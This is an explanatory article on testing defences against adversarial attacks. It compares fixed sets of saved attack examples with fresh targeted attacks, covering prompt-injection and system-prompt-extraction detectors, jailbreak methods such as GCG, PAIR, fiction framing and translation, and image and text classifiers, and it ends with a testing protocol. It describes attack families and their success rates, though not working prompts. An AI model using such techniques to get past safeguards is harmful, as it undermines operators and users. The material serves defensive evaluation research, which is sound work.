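Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, found the same weakness in a stronger system, which scored 79.55 on the form of the attack it had trained on and 46.85 on a changed form. When they put the training sentences in random places and varied the false answers, the score on the changed form rose to 77.06. This is a real improvement, but the changed form differed only in those two ways, so after the new training it was no longer a new kind of attack.

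Jia and Liang also measured transfer among four systems. The table gives average scores for the attack described above and for a second one, which searched for a string of ten words, usually gibberish, by querying a system many times. The averages are calculated from their results for each pair of systems.

| Attack | Run on the system itself | Made for another system |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting sentence | 31.3 | 36.1 |
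| Searched string of words | 6.7 | 51.0 |

Without an attack, the four systems averaged 75.7. A fixed set of distracting sentences was therefore almost as hard as a fresh attack, while a fixed set of strings found by search was far easier. The sentences came from general rules and exploited a weakness that all four systems shared. The search adapted each string to one system, and the strings had much less effect on the others.

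### Holding out whole families

Splitting prompts at random into training and test sets can hide how much a defence depends on familiar attacks. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) trained a classifier to recognise prompt injections. It scored 100% accuracy on a random split, where about 70% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. When Akhi held out three types of attack from training (encoded instructions, instructions split into parts, and attacks in other languages), accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with 66.0% for labelling every prompt malicious.

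Results varied widely between attack types, which the average does not show. In a repeat of the held-out test, the classifier caught every attack of the types it had trained on, but only 88.1% of the split instructions and 18.2% of the encoded ones, which it had not trained on.

Adding 24 examples of split and encoded attacks to a classifier's training data raised its accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test set of those two attack types and harmless prompts. But the classifier seems to have learned to treat encoding itself as a sign of an attack. On another set with unfamiliar encodings, it caught 96.0% of the malicious prompts, but its accuracy on harmless encoded prompts fell from 92.0% to 9.3%, a drop that a held-out set containing only attacks would not have shown.

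Whether an attack family counts as unseen depends on what the defence was trained on. ProtectAI v2, a published detector, scored 93.6% on Akhi's held-out test and caught all 300 encoded attacks, probably because its training data covered more types. On a public set of injections written by people, it caught only 36.7%. A classifier from the company deepset caught 98.3% of those after training on another part of the same set. Users can't judge from a public benchmark how either product handles new attacks unless they know what each was trained on.

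Some defences generalise across attack families. *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a jailbreak defence that rescales selected components of a language model, rejected 96.58% of attacks on average after training on three kinds of harmful prompt. After training only on plain harmful requests, without any jailbreaks, it still rejected 96.44%.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions, leaving out one family of attacks at a time. On average, it detected 99.98% of attacks from the omitted families, with no false alarms. The detector looks for patterns of similar queries within a session, so it can recognise an unfamiliar attack that produces such a pattern. The result is weaker evidence about attacks that don't.

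### Antares-Smaug

*Antares-Smaug*, published in November 2026, shows in more detail what carries over between families. It tests Laya, an open model that reads a text and chooses among named options, such as the possible topics of a support ticket. The attacks are 81 prepared edits, applied the same way for every model, so this is a fixed-set test.

The researchers could use four families of attacks to build defences: sentences telling the model what to choose, labels planted in the text, character noise and irrelevant filler. They held out nine other families. For the training experiment, they fine-tuned the released model on 2,818 ordinary examples and 761 extra ones.

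1. For the control, the extra examples were unchanged copies of existing ones.
2. For four other models, the extra examples were the same copies with attacks from one build family added.
3. For a fifth, they contained attacks from all four build families.

The control matters because even extra training without attacks can change a model's robustness. The table compares the control with the model trained on all four families. It gives attack success rates (%) on items that both models got right before the attack.

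| Attacks | Used in training? | Control | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and planted labels | Yes | 20.0 | 0.4 |
| New instructions, imitation replies and false claims of approval | No | 33.4 | 3.4 |
| Disguised instructions and filler naming an option | No | 15.1 | 6.6 |
| Altered option descriptions and decoy options | No | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Unicode tricks and new irrelevant filler | No | 25.4 | 20.2 |

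The fall from 33.4% to 3.4% is weaker evidence of generalisation than it looks, because the sentences in the second row resemble those in the first. Nearly all of them name the option that the attacker wants. Training on instructions alone cut attack success in the second row by 30.0 percentage points, and training on planted labels alone cut it by 29.1. The researchers had predicted that training on one family would help little against the others, and they report that this prediction failed. For these attacks, the model evidently learned something broader than the wording of a single family.

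For character edits, by contrast, training on character noise cut the success rate of character-noise attacks by only 5.8 points, and that of the held-out Unicode tricks by 3.7. The model hadn't learned to resist character noise very well, so the weak result on Unicode tricks is not simply a failure to generalise. To interpret a poor score on a held-out family, an evaluator also needs the score on the families used in training.

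To estimate how much results vary by chance, the researchers repeated an earlier fine-tune with a second random seed. Success rates in the two runs differed by an average of 1.1 points across 13 families. The 5.8-point cut is larger, but the researchers trained the control and the models with added attacks only once each, so the amount of noise in this comparison is less certain. The 30-point cuts are too large for that uncertainty to matter.

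The small difference between seeds is consistent with Si and colleagues' experiment, in which most examples made for one copy of a model failed on another. The edits in *Antares-Smaug* weren't searched for on either copy and, like Jia and Liang's distracting sentences, were general enough to affect both.

The study also shows that a held-out test can easily lose its value, because knowing which attack families it contains can be enough to improve a defence's score. The researchers wrote two programs to clean the text before the model reads it, and neither was trained on held-out examples. They based one only on the build families and finalised its code before seeing any held-out results. It cut the success rate of the build families' instructions and planted labels by 72%, but that of the held-out sentences by only 27%. They also wrote the other program before seeing results, but with the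 list of held-out families in mind. It cut the success rate of the held-out sentences by more than half, and that of the Unicode tricks from 34.9% to 1.5%.

This evidence comes from one base model and synthetic texts with labels written by language models. Most attack families had only about five versions. The same people wrote the build and held-out attacks, and another team's new attacks might be harder to withstand.

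### Same order, different success rates

The researchers compared the released model with their earlier fine-tune on 45 attacks that aimed at a particular option. The rank correlation between the two sets of success rates was 0.95, so the attacks that worked best on one model mostly worked best on the other. But sentence attacks succeeded 55.8% of the time on average against the released model and 31.2% against the fine-tune.

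These results are compatible because a rank correlation ignores the rates themselves. It compares each attack's position in the two lists. If $d_i$ is the difference between attack $i$'s two positions and there are $n$ attacks with no ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Suppose four attacks succeed 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the time on one model, and 8%, 6%, 4% and 2% of the time on another. The attacks rank in the same order on both models, so every rank difference $d_i$ is zero and the rank correlation is 1, even though each attack succeeds only a tenth as often on the second model.

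This can happen if fine-tuning makes a model more resistant to every attack without changing which attacks are strongest. For example, each attack might raise the score of the attacker's option by a certain amount, and succeed on an item if that amount exceeds the correct option's lead. Increasing all the leads would lower every success rate, but a stronger attack would still succeed at least as often as a weaker one.

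A high correlation is also easier to get when the attacks differ greatly in strength. Here, altered descriptions succeeded about 2% of the time on both models, while imitating the model's own output succeeded 85.6% of the time on one and 60.6% on the other. The order could be less stable among attacks of similar strength.

An evaluator could therefore use results from the released model to decide which attacks to try first on a fine-tuned version, but would have to run them on that version to find out how often they succeed. The correlation also doesn't show whether an attack succeeds on the same items with both models.

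### Training on frozen examples

The choice between saved and fresh examples also matters when designers train a defence. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) reports a control experiment with models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The attacker could slightly change six numerical fields, such as age and working hours.

They trained one version of each model on the original data plus ten adversarial copies, made by attacking an ordinary model with fixed parameters. For another version, they kept making new adversarial examples by attacking the model as it trained. They then ran new attacks on every finished model. The table gives attack success rates (%) when each field could change by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, the smallest nonzero limit they used.

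| Training | Logistic regression | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.68 | 5.26 |
| With frozen adversarial copies | 15.44 | 45.96 |
| With fresh adversarial examples | 0.77 | 0.84 |

Training on frozen copies was worse than having no defence. At the largest limit, attacks on the neural network trained this way succeeded 93.61% of the time, compared with 18.64% after ordinary training. It was slightly more accurate on clean data than the ordinary network, so testing on clean data would not have revealed the weakness. Rivas and Frank kept only averages for the frozen-copy models, so the variation between runs is unknown, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

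The mathematics of logistic regression suggests a cause. If the model has weights $w$ and gives probability $p$ to the label $y = 1$, the gradient of its error with respect to the input is

$$(p - y)\,w.$$

Since $p$ lies between 0 and 1, this points along $-w$ for every high earner and along $+w$ for everyone else. An attack on a frozen model therefore shifts high earners in one direction and everyone else in the opposite direction. A new model trained on these examples can learn to predict the correct label from the shift, but a fresh attack on that model can supply the wrong shift. If the training examples are regenerated as the model changes, the direction changes too, and this shortcut is much less useful. This explanation is an inference from the formula, and the experiment doesn't test it.

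A model that had learned the shortcut would probably do well on new copies made from the same frozen source. An evaluator who used those copies as a fixed set could mistake a harmful defence for a good one.

### One fresh attack is still one kind of attack

A targeted attack tries only the changes its method can make. For example, a search over synonyms won't find a weakness to invisible characters, however many queries it uses.

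Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured the effect with image classifiers. They trained models against one attack and then ran six others afresh on each model, including attacks that warped the image or added fog or snow. To make attacks of different strength comparable, they scored a model $M$ against an attack $A$ by

$$100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}.$$

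Here $\varepsilon_k$ is one of six sizes of change, $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the model's accuracy under attack, and $\mathrm{ATA}$ is the best accuracy achieved by training against that attack. A score of 100 means the model does as well as models trained against the attack.

The table shows models trained against the usual attack, which limits how much any pixel may change.

| Pixel limit in training | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Score against the usual attack | Average score against the six others |
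|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against one attack helped against the others at first. But when the limit rose from 4 to 16, the score against the usual attack improved by 17 points while the average against the others fell by almost 5 points. An evaluator who ran only the usual attack would have chosen the model that was worse at resisting new attacks.

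Lower accuracy on clean images can't be the whole reason, because a model trained with a limit on the total size of the change had only 68.3% clean accuracy but averaged 50.5 against the six other attacks. Kang and colleagues' test uses held-out families of attack and generates the attacks afresh, so it covers new kinds of attack without relying on examples made for another model.

### Attackers who respond

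Even a fixed set can hint at what a responding attacker might achieve if the evaluator looks beyond the average. In *Antares-Smaug*, a single held-out attack succeeded 5.3% of the time on average against the model trained on all four build families. An attacker who could try all 34 held-out attacks on each item would have succeeded 57.9% of the time. The successful attacks were spread over many items, so each one looked harmless by itself.

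That calculation still covers only attacks the researchers had already written, not those an attacker would find by searching against the defended model. Such a search may change which defence looks better. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two training methods, ACT and BCT, using an attacking model trained separately against each defended model. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, BCT did better on the fixed tests, but the trained attacker's success rate was 57.4% against BCT and 37.0% against ACT. In the tests by He and colleagues, too, a low attack success rate on fixed prompts didn't guarantee a low one under live attack.

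Nayan and colleagues tested their leakage detector on held-out attack families and against two existing attacks that revise their queries after each reply. With the detector in place, these two attacks recovered the exact hidden instructions in at most 1% of cases and a matching passage in at most 9%. This is good evidence that the detector works against those two methods. The researchers excluded attackers who spread queries over several accounts, which would deprive the detector of the history it relies on.

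## When is a fixed set the right test, and how should both be run?

A fixed set is the right main test for a defence only if attackers can neither query the model nor train a good copy of it. It is also a useful second test for almost any defence, because it takes little compute and everyone can test on the same examples. Evaluators need a targeted attack to support claims about attackers who respond to the model, though targeted attacks have practical faults too.

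### The same examples for every model

Identical examples are most useful for checking whether an update has made a model worse. Suppose a set contains 1,000 altered texts, each made from a different input. The old version of a classifier gets 700 right and the new version 680. Let $b$ be the number of texts that only the old version gets right and $c$ the number that only the new version gets right. If the update made no real difference, the statistic

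$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

will rarely be larger than 2. With 30 texts lost and 10 gained, $z$ is 3.2, which is good evidence of a regression. With 170 lost and 150 gained, it is 1.1, which could easily be chance. The totals are 700 and 680 in both cases, so only a text-by-text comparison can tell them apart. It also gives developers a list of the texts that the update broke.

A team can pair the results of two targeted attacks in the same way if both start from the same clean inputs. But each search depends partly on chance, which adds noise to the comparison.

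A team should generate the set by attacking a third model, not the old version. If the examples came from the old version, almost any change would look like progress, as a new random seed did in Si and colleagues' experiment. The team should also test a copy of the old version retrained with a new seed, as a baseline. Even then, a good result shows only that the new version still handles these particular texts.

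### Cost and repeatability

Targeted attacks on language models can take a lot of compute. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, measure this in forward passes, each of which is one run of the model. GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for a suffix, needs 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes per request at its default settings. PAIR, in which one language model keeps revising prompts for another, needs up to 60,000 forward passes, plus the compute for judging the replies.

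Replaying a saved prompt and generating a 500-token reply takes about 500 passes through the model. By this rough measure, PAIR uses up to 120 times as much compute per request, and GCG about 500 times as much. Zhang and colleagues argue that Jailbreak Distillation saves compute because it runs the heavy attacks only once, when someone builds the set. The saving matters a lot for a public ranking of hundreds of models. It is a weaker reason for a company with one product to skip a targeted attack before release, especially since Beyer and colleagues found that GCG can succeed often with far fewer steps than its default.

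Tests on fixed sets are also easier to repeat. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several set-ups that a careful researcher might choose, varying details such as the chat template and numerical precision. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% without a system prompt. Using saved prompts removes the variation from the search, but results still depend on the tested model's settings.

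The number of replies per request can matter even more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 2 on 50 unmodified harmful requests. A judge model counted no successes with one reply per request, but with 100 replies it counted at least one success on half of the requests. An informal check by hand put that figure at about 42%.

### Labels, leakage and ageing

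People can check the labels of a fixed set once, and everyone who uses it later benefits. This check matters because text attacks can produce many invalid examples. In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023), annotators judged the output of three kinds of text attack. They accepted as valid only 25.5% of the texts from an attack that picks replacement words from context, 20.0% from one that swaps synonyms and 31.5% from one that adds typing errors.

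A targeted attack produces new texts for every model, so with ten models and 500 inputs, people might have to read 5,000 texts instead of 500. They can read a sample instead. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 outputs by hand for each new attack or defence. A sample that size has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points, so people could notice that most successes are invalid but couldn't settle a close comparison.

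Once a checked set is public, developers can train on it, deliberately or not. Beyer and colleagues found that a model trained to resist attacks looked more robust when the test examples came from the dataset it was trained on or a similar one. They recommend separate training and test portions, and new held-out sets at regular intervals, such as every quarter. Scores on a new set can't be compared with scores on the old one, so earlier models need to be rerun, but this takes little compute.

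Targeted tests also go out of date. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) generate new examples against every defended text model, using TextFooler and another attack, TextBugger. Both attacks come from the TextAttack library, and neither it nor the other library they considered includes attacks from after 2020. So although the examples were new, a designer in 2025 had known the methods for years.

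### When attackers can only send prepared examples

The strongest argument for relying on a fixed set is that some attackers have no better option than transferring examples made on another model. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation*, argue that transferred attacks are the practical threat because they require no knowledge of the target's design, parameters or training data. They also report that adversarial training, which protects against stronger attackers, cuts a standard ImageNet classifier's accuracy on clean images from 76% to 64% with a pixel limit below 2. A designer who faces only transferred attacks may reasonably not want to lose that accuracy.

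Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) set out such a claim carefully in *PubDef*. They assume attackers can use any public model and any known attack on it, but can't train their own model or query the target repeatedly. The operator is responsible for keeping the parameters secret and limiting queries. PubDef trains a classifier on adversarial examples from three or four public models, chosen to cover different training methods.

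To test PubDef, Sitawarin and colleagues combined 24 public models with 11 attacks, which gave 264 transferred attacks. They reported accuracy under the attack that lowered it most overall. The table compares PubDef with the most robust adversarially trained model of the same design.

| Dataset and defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under the most damaging transferred attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
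| CIFAR-10, PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 85.3 | 68.8 |
| ImageNet, PubDef | 78.6 | 63.0 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 63.0 | 36.2 |

This test fits the claim well. Half of the source models had robust training, and examples made on several models at once did no more damage than the best single-source attack. But the rules let attackers submit more than one input, so they could try different attacks on the same image. The reported score uses one attack for all images, so it is too high for an attacker who does this.

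The evidence about unfamiliar sources is also weaker than it looks. PubDef's training used at most four of the 264 attacks, and accuracy under the worst of the others was 1.7 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 7.6 points lower on ImageNet. However, the sources used in training included examples of every method used to train the test sources. When Sitawarin and colleagues left out either of two methods, accuracy fell by about 30 points. For ImageNet, they had also replaced one training source after testing against all the public models, so the "unseen" sources had influenced the design.

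Sitawarin and colleagues report that PubDef fails outside its stated limits. A direct gradient attack reduced its accuracy to 0%. An attack that uses only the model's scores reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 55.2% after 100 queries and 8.8% after 1,000. Adding an existing defence against query attacks, which puts random noise on the input, raised accuracy after 1,000 queries to as much as 79.8%. They also warn that a well-funded attacker could train a private source model. Anyone who deploys PubDef therefore needs the secrecy and query limits too.

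### MAPE

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MAPE*, make a similar claim for a network that, like the winner of the 2017 competition, cleans an image before the classifier receives it. They trained it on examples from ten kinds of image model. The table shows accuracy (%) on Mini-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, under the most damaging attack from each source.

| Where the images came from | No defence | Adversarial training | MAPE |
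|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 76.4 | 58.4 | 74.9 |
| Unfamiliar convolutional networks | 0.4 | 55.6 | 68.8 |
| An unfamiliar transformer | 26.8 | 56.2 | 64.3 |
| The attacker's copy of the defended model | 1.1 | 29.0 | 51.3 |
| The defended model itself | 0.0 | 15.4 | 0.1 |

Convolutional networks and transformers are two broad designs for image models, and all of MAPE's training sources were convolutional. Images made on the transformer damaged the undefended model less than those made on convolutional networks, but they damaged MAPE more. An evaluator who chose sources by how much they damaged an undefended model would have left out the transformer, even though it was the harder test for MAPE.

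The fourth row also matters for MAPE's claim. The attackers in that row knew the design and the training data, and trained their own copy with different starting parameters. This is still a transferred attack because they never used the deployed model. The average of over 71.5% on Mini-ImageNet in the paper's summary applies only to attackers who can't make such a copy. The attackers in the Gmail malware study made good copies, so a designer who assumes attackers can't do this should explain what prevents it.

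BIM, one of the attacks that Liu and colleagues call unknown, is similar to PGD, which they used to train the defence. Both follow the gradient in repeated small steps. They also tested no attacks that query the model. The results support using MAPE where outsiders can neither observe the model's answers nor reproduce its training. Where attackers might obtain the model, adversarial training is better, although its protection is still weak (15.4%, compared with 0.1% for MAPE).

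### What goes wrong with targeted attacks

Targeted attacks give misleading comparisons when some have more tries than others. Nguyen and colleagues compared two jailbreak methods on Vicuna, a small language model. One presents the request as fiction, and the other keeps rewording it. The rewording attack succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 replies, and the fictional one on 32% with only one. When both could use up to five, the rewording attack's rate fell to 16% and the fictional one's rose to 66%. The number of replies can't explain the whole reversal, because the rewording attack also went from five parallel searches to one. A team that tests its own defence with a short search and a rival's with a long one could reverse the ranking of the defences in a similar way.

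The choice of settings can matter as much. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran PAIR on 100 harmful requests with each of the three sets of instructions that its designers released. The best set succeeded on 69% of requests to Mistral 7B, but at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. They also tried 36 settings of an attack that encodes requests. The average setting succeeded on 16% and the best on 81%, and for every request, at least one setting succeeded. Some of the extra successes may come from making more attempts, since repeating a single setting would probably produce new successes too. Still, an evaluator who runs one default setting could badly underestimate the attack.

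Using the same settings for every model doesn't guarantee an equally hard test either. The attacks that Wang and Lin use rely on the model's confidence scores to guide their search. They cite earlier work showing that badly calibrated confidence can misdirect this search and make a model look more robust than it is. This is the text equivalent of gradient masking in image models.

The judge can also distort the results. An attack that translates requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when Nguyen and colleagues counted every reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when a judge model also assessed whether the reply was specific and convincing. They read 50 of Vicuna's replies to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million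 replies and found model-specific discrepancies of up to 24%, even between models derived from the same base. Fixed prompts have the same problem, because every model's replies still need judging.

### Running both tests

A team can run both tests from the same clean inputs and save most of the work by replaying the examples that the targeted attacks produce. The protocol below assumes a text classifier, with notes where language models differ.

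1. State what the attacker can do. This includes access to the parameters, the number of queries, the ability to train a copy, the limits on changes and what counts as success. Chouldechova and colleagues treat direct and transferred attacks as different conditions, so their success rates answer different questions. Chen and colleagues point out that testers usually have full access to their own model. They can use it to find weaknesses that the stated attacker might miss, but should report those results separately.

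2. Build a matrix of source and defended models. Train the ordinary model and each defence with several random seeds, attack every resulting model and replay all the saved examples on all the others. With an ordinary model, two defences and five seeds each, this takes 15 attack runs and gives 225 scores. The 15 scores on the diagonal come from targeted attacks, and the other 210 measure transfer. Defended models should be among the sources, because MAPE's results were much worse against copies of itself.

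3. Keep the unfiltered pool, with the clean text in place of any failed attack. A filtered subset can be an extra result, with the source models marked.

4. Hold out source and attack families. Before the designers start, someone else should set aside at least one base model and one kind of attack. New seeds of a familiar base model aren't enough, as the 30-point drop in PubDef's accuracy suggests. The designers should fix the defence before they see any results on the held-out families.

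5. Attack each defended model with a fixed budget. Every model should face the same settings and the same maximum number of queries, and the report should give results at several budgets, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 queries. For a language model, the team should also send each request unchanged and collect as many replies as the attack does. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this baseline because it separates the effect of the altered prompt from that of extra tries.

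6. Adapt the attack to the defence. Someone who understands the defence should change the attack to get around it, within the same query budget, and spend a similar amount of time on each defence. Keep the standard attack's result as well, since the difference shows how much adaptation mattered. To check the attack, run it on a weakened version of the model that is certain to have adversarial examples.

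7. Check the labels. People who can't see the models' answers should read a random sample of successful examples from each source and each targeted attack. If many are invalid, the team should remove invalid examples from the whole set, or tighten the rules and rerun the attacks. For a language model, people should check a sample of the judge's decisions on every model.

8. Report both scores and the worst case per input. In one test by Chen and colleagues, a RoBERTa model correctly classified 90.1% of slightly altered texts on average, but it classified every altered version correctly for only 35.5% of the original texts. Publishing the result for each input lets others add a new attack later without repeating the old ones.

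### Reading the results

Suppose a team has used this protocol to test two defences on 500 film reviews. The invented figures below are accuracies (%), averaged over five seeds. The first row is for an ordinary model that differs from the source models only in its seed. The last column gives the strict score across all the other columns.

| Model | Clean | Fixed set, familiar sources | Fixed set, held-out sources | Standard attack | Adapted attack | Worst case per review |
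|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, new seed | 94 | 62 | 60 | 8 | – | 6 |
| Defence A | 93 | 88 | 70 | 55 | 12 | 10 |
| Defence B | 91 | 74 | 73 | 41 | 38 | 35 |

The fixed-set scores are meaningful only when compared with the first row. Defence A scores 88% on familiar sources, but an undefended model with a new seed scores 62%, so the defence adds 26 points. On held-out sources, it adds only 10. Defence B adds 12 points on familiar sources and 13 on held-out ones, which suggests that its benefit doesn't depend on whether the sources are familiar.

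Defence A also does better under the standard attack, so a team that stopped there would choose it. Under the adapted attack, however, A scores 12% and B scores 38%. Defence A would still be the better choice against attackers who can only send examples from familiar sources, but B is better if attackers can query the model or study the defence.

The last two columns are a check on the adapted attack. For defence B, the other tests found failures that the adapted attack had missed on only 3% of reviews. If the worst case had been 20% instead of 35%, the other tests would have found such failures on 18% of reviews, and the team would need to fix the adapted attack before publishing its score.

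A team with less money can test fewer reviews and still run every step. With 150 reviews, the margin of error is about eight points either way, by Beyer and colleagues' calculation. That is enough to detect defence A's fall from 55% to 12% under the adapted attack, but not to tell whether 73% on held-out sources is really better than 70%.
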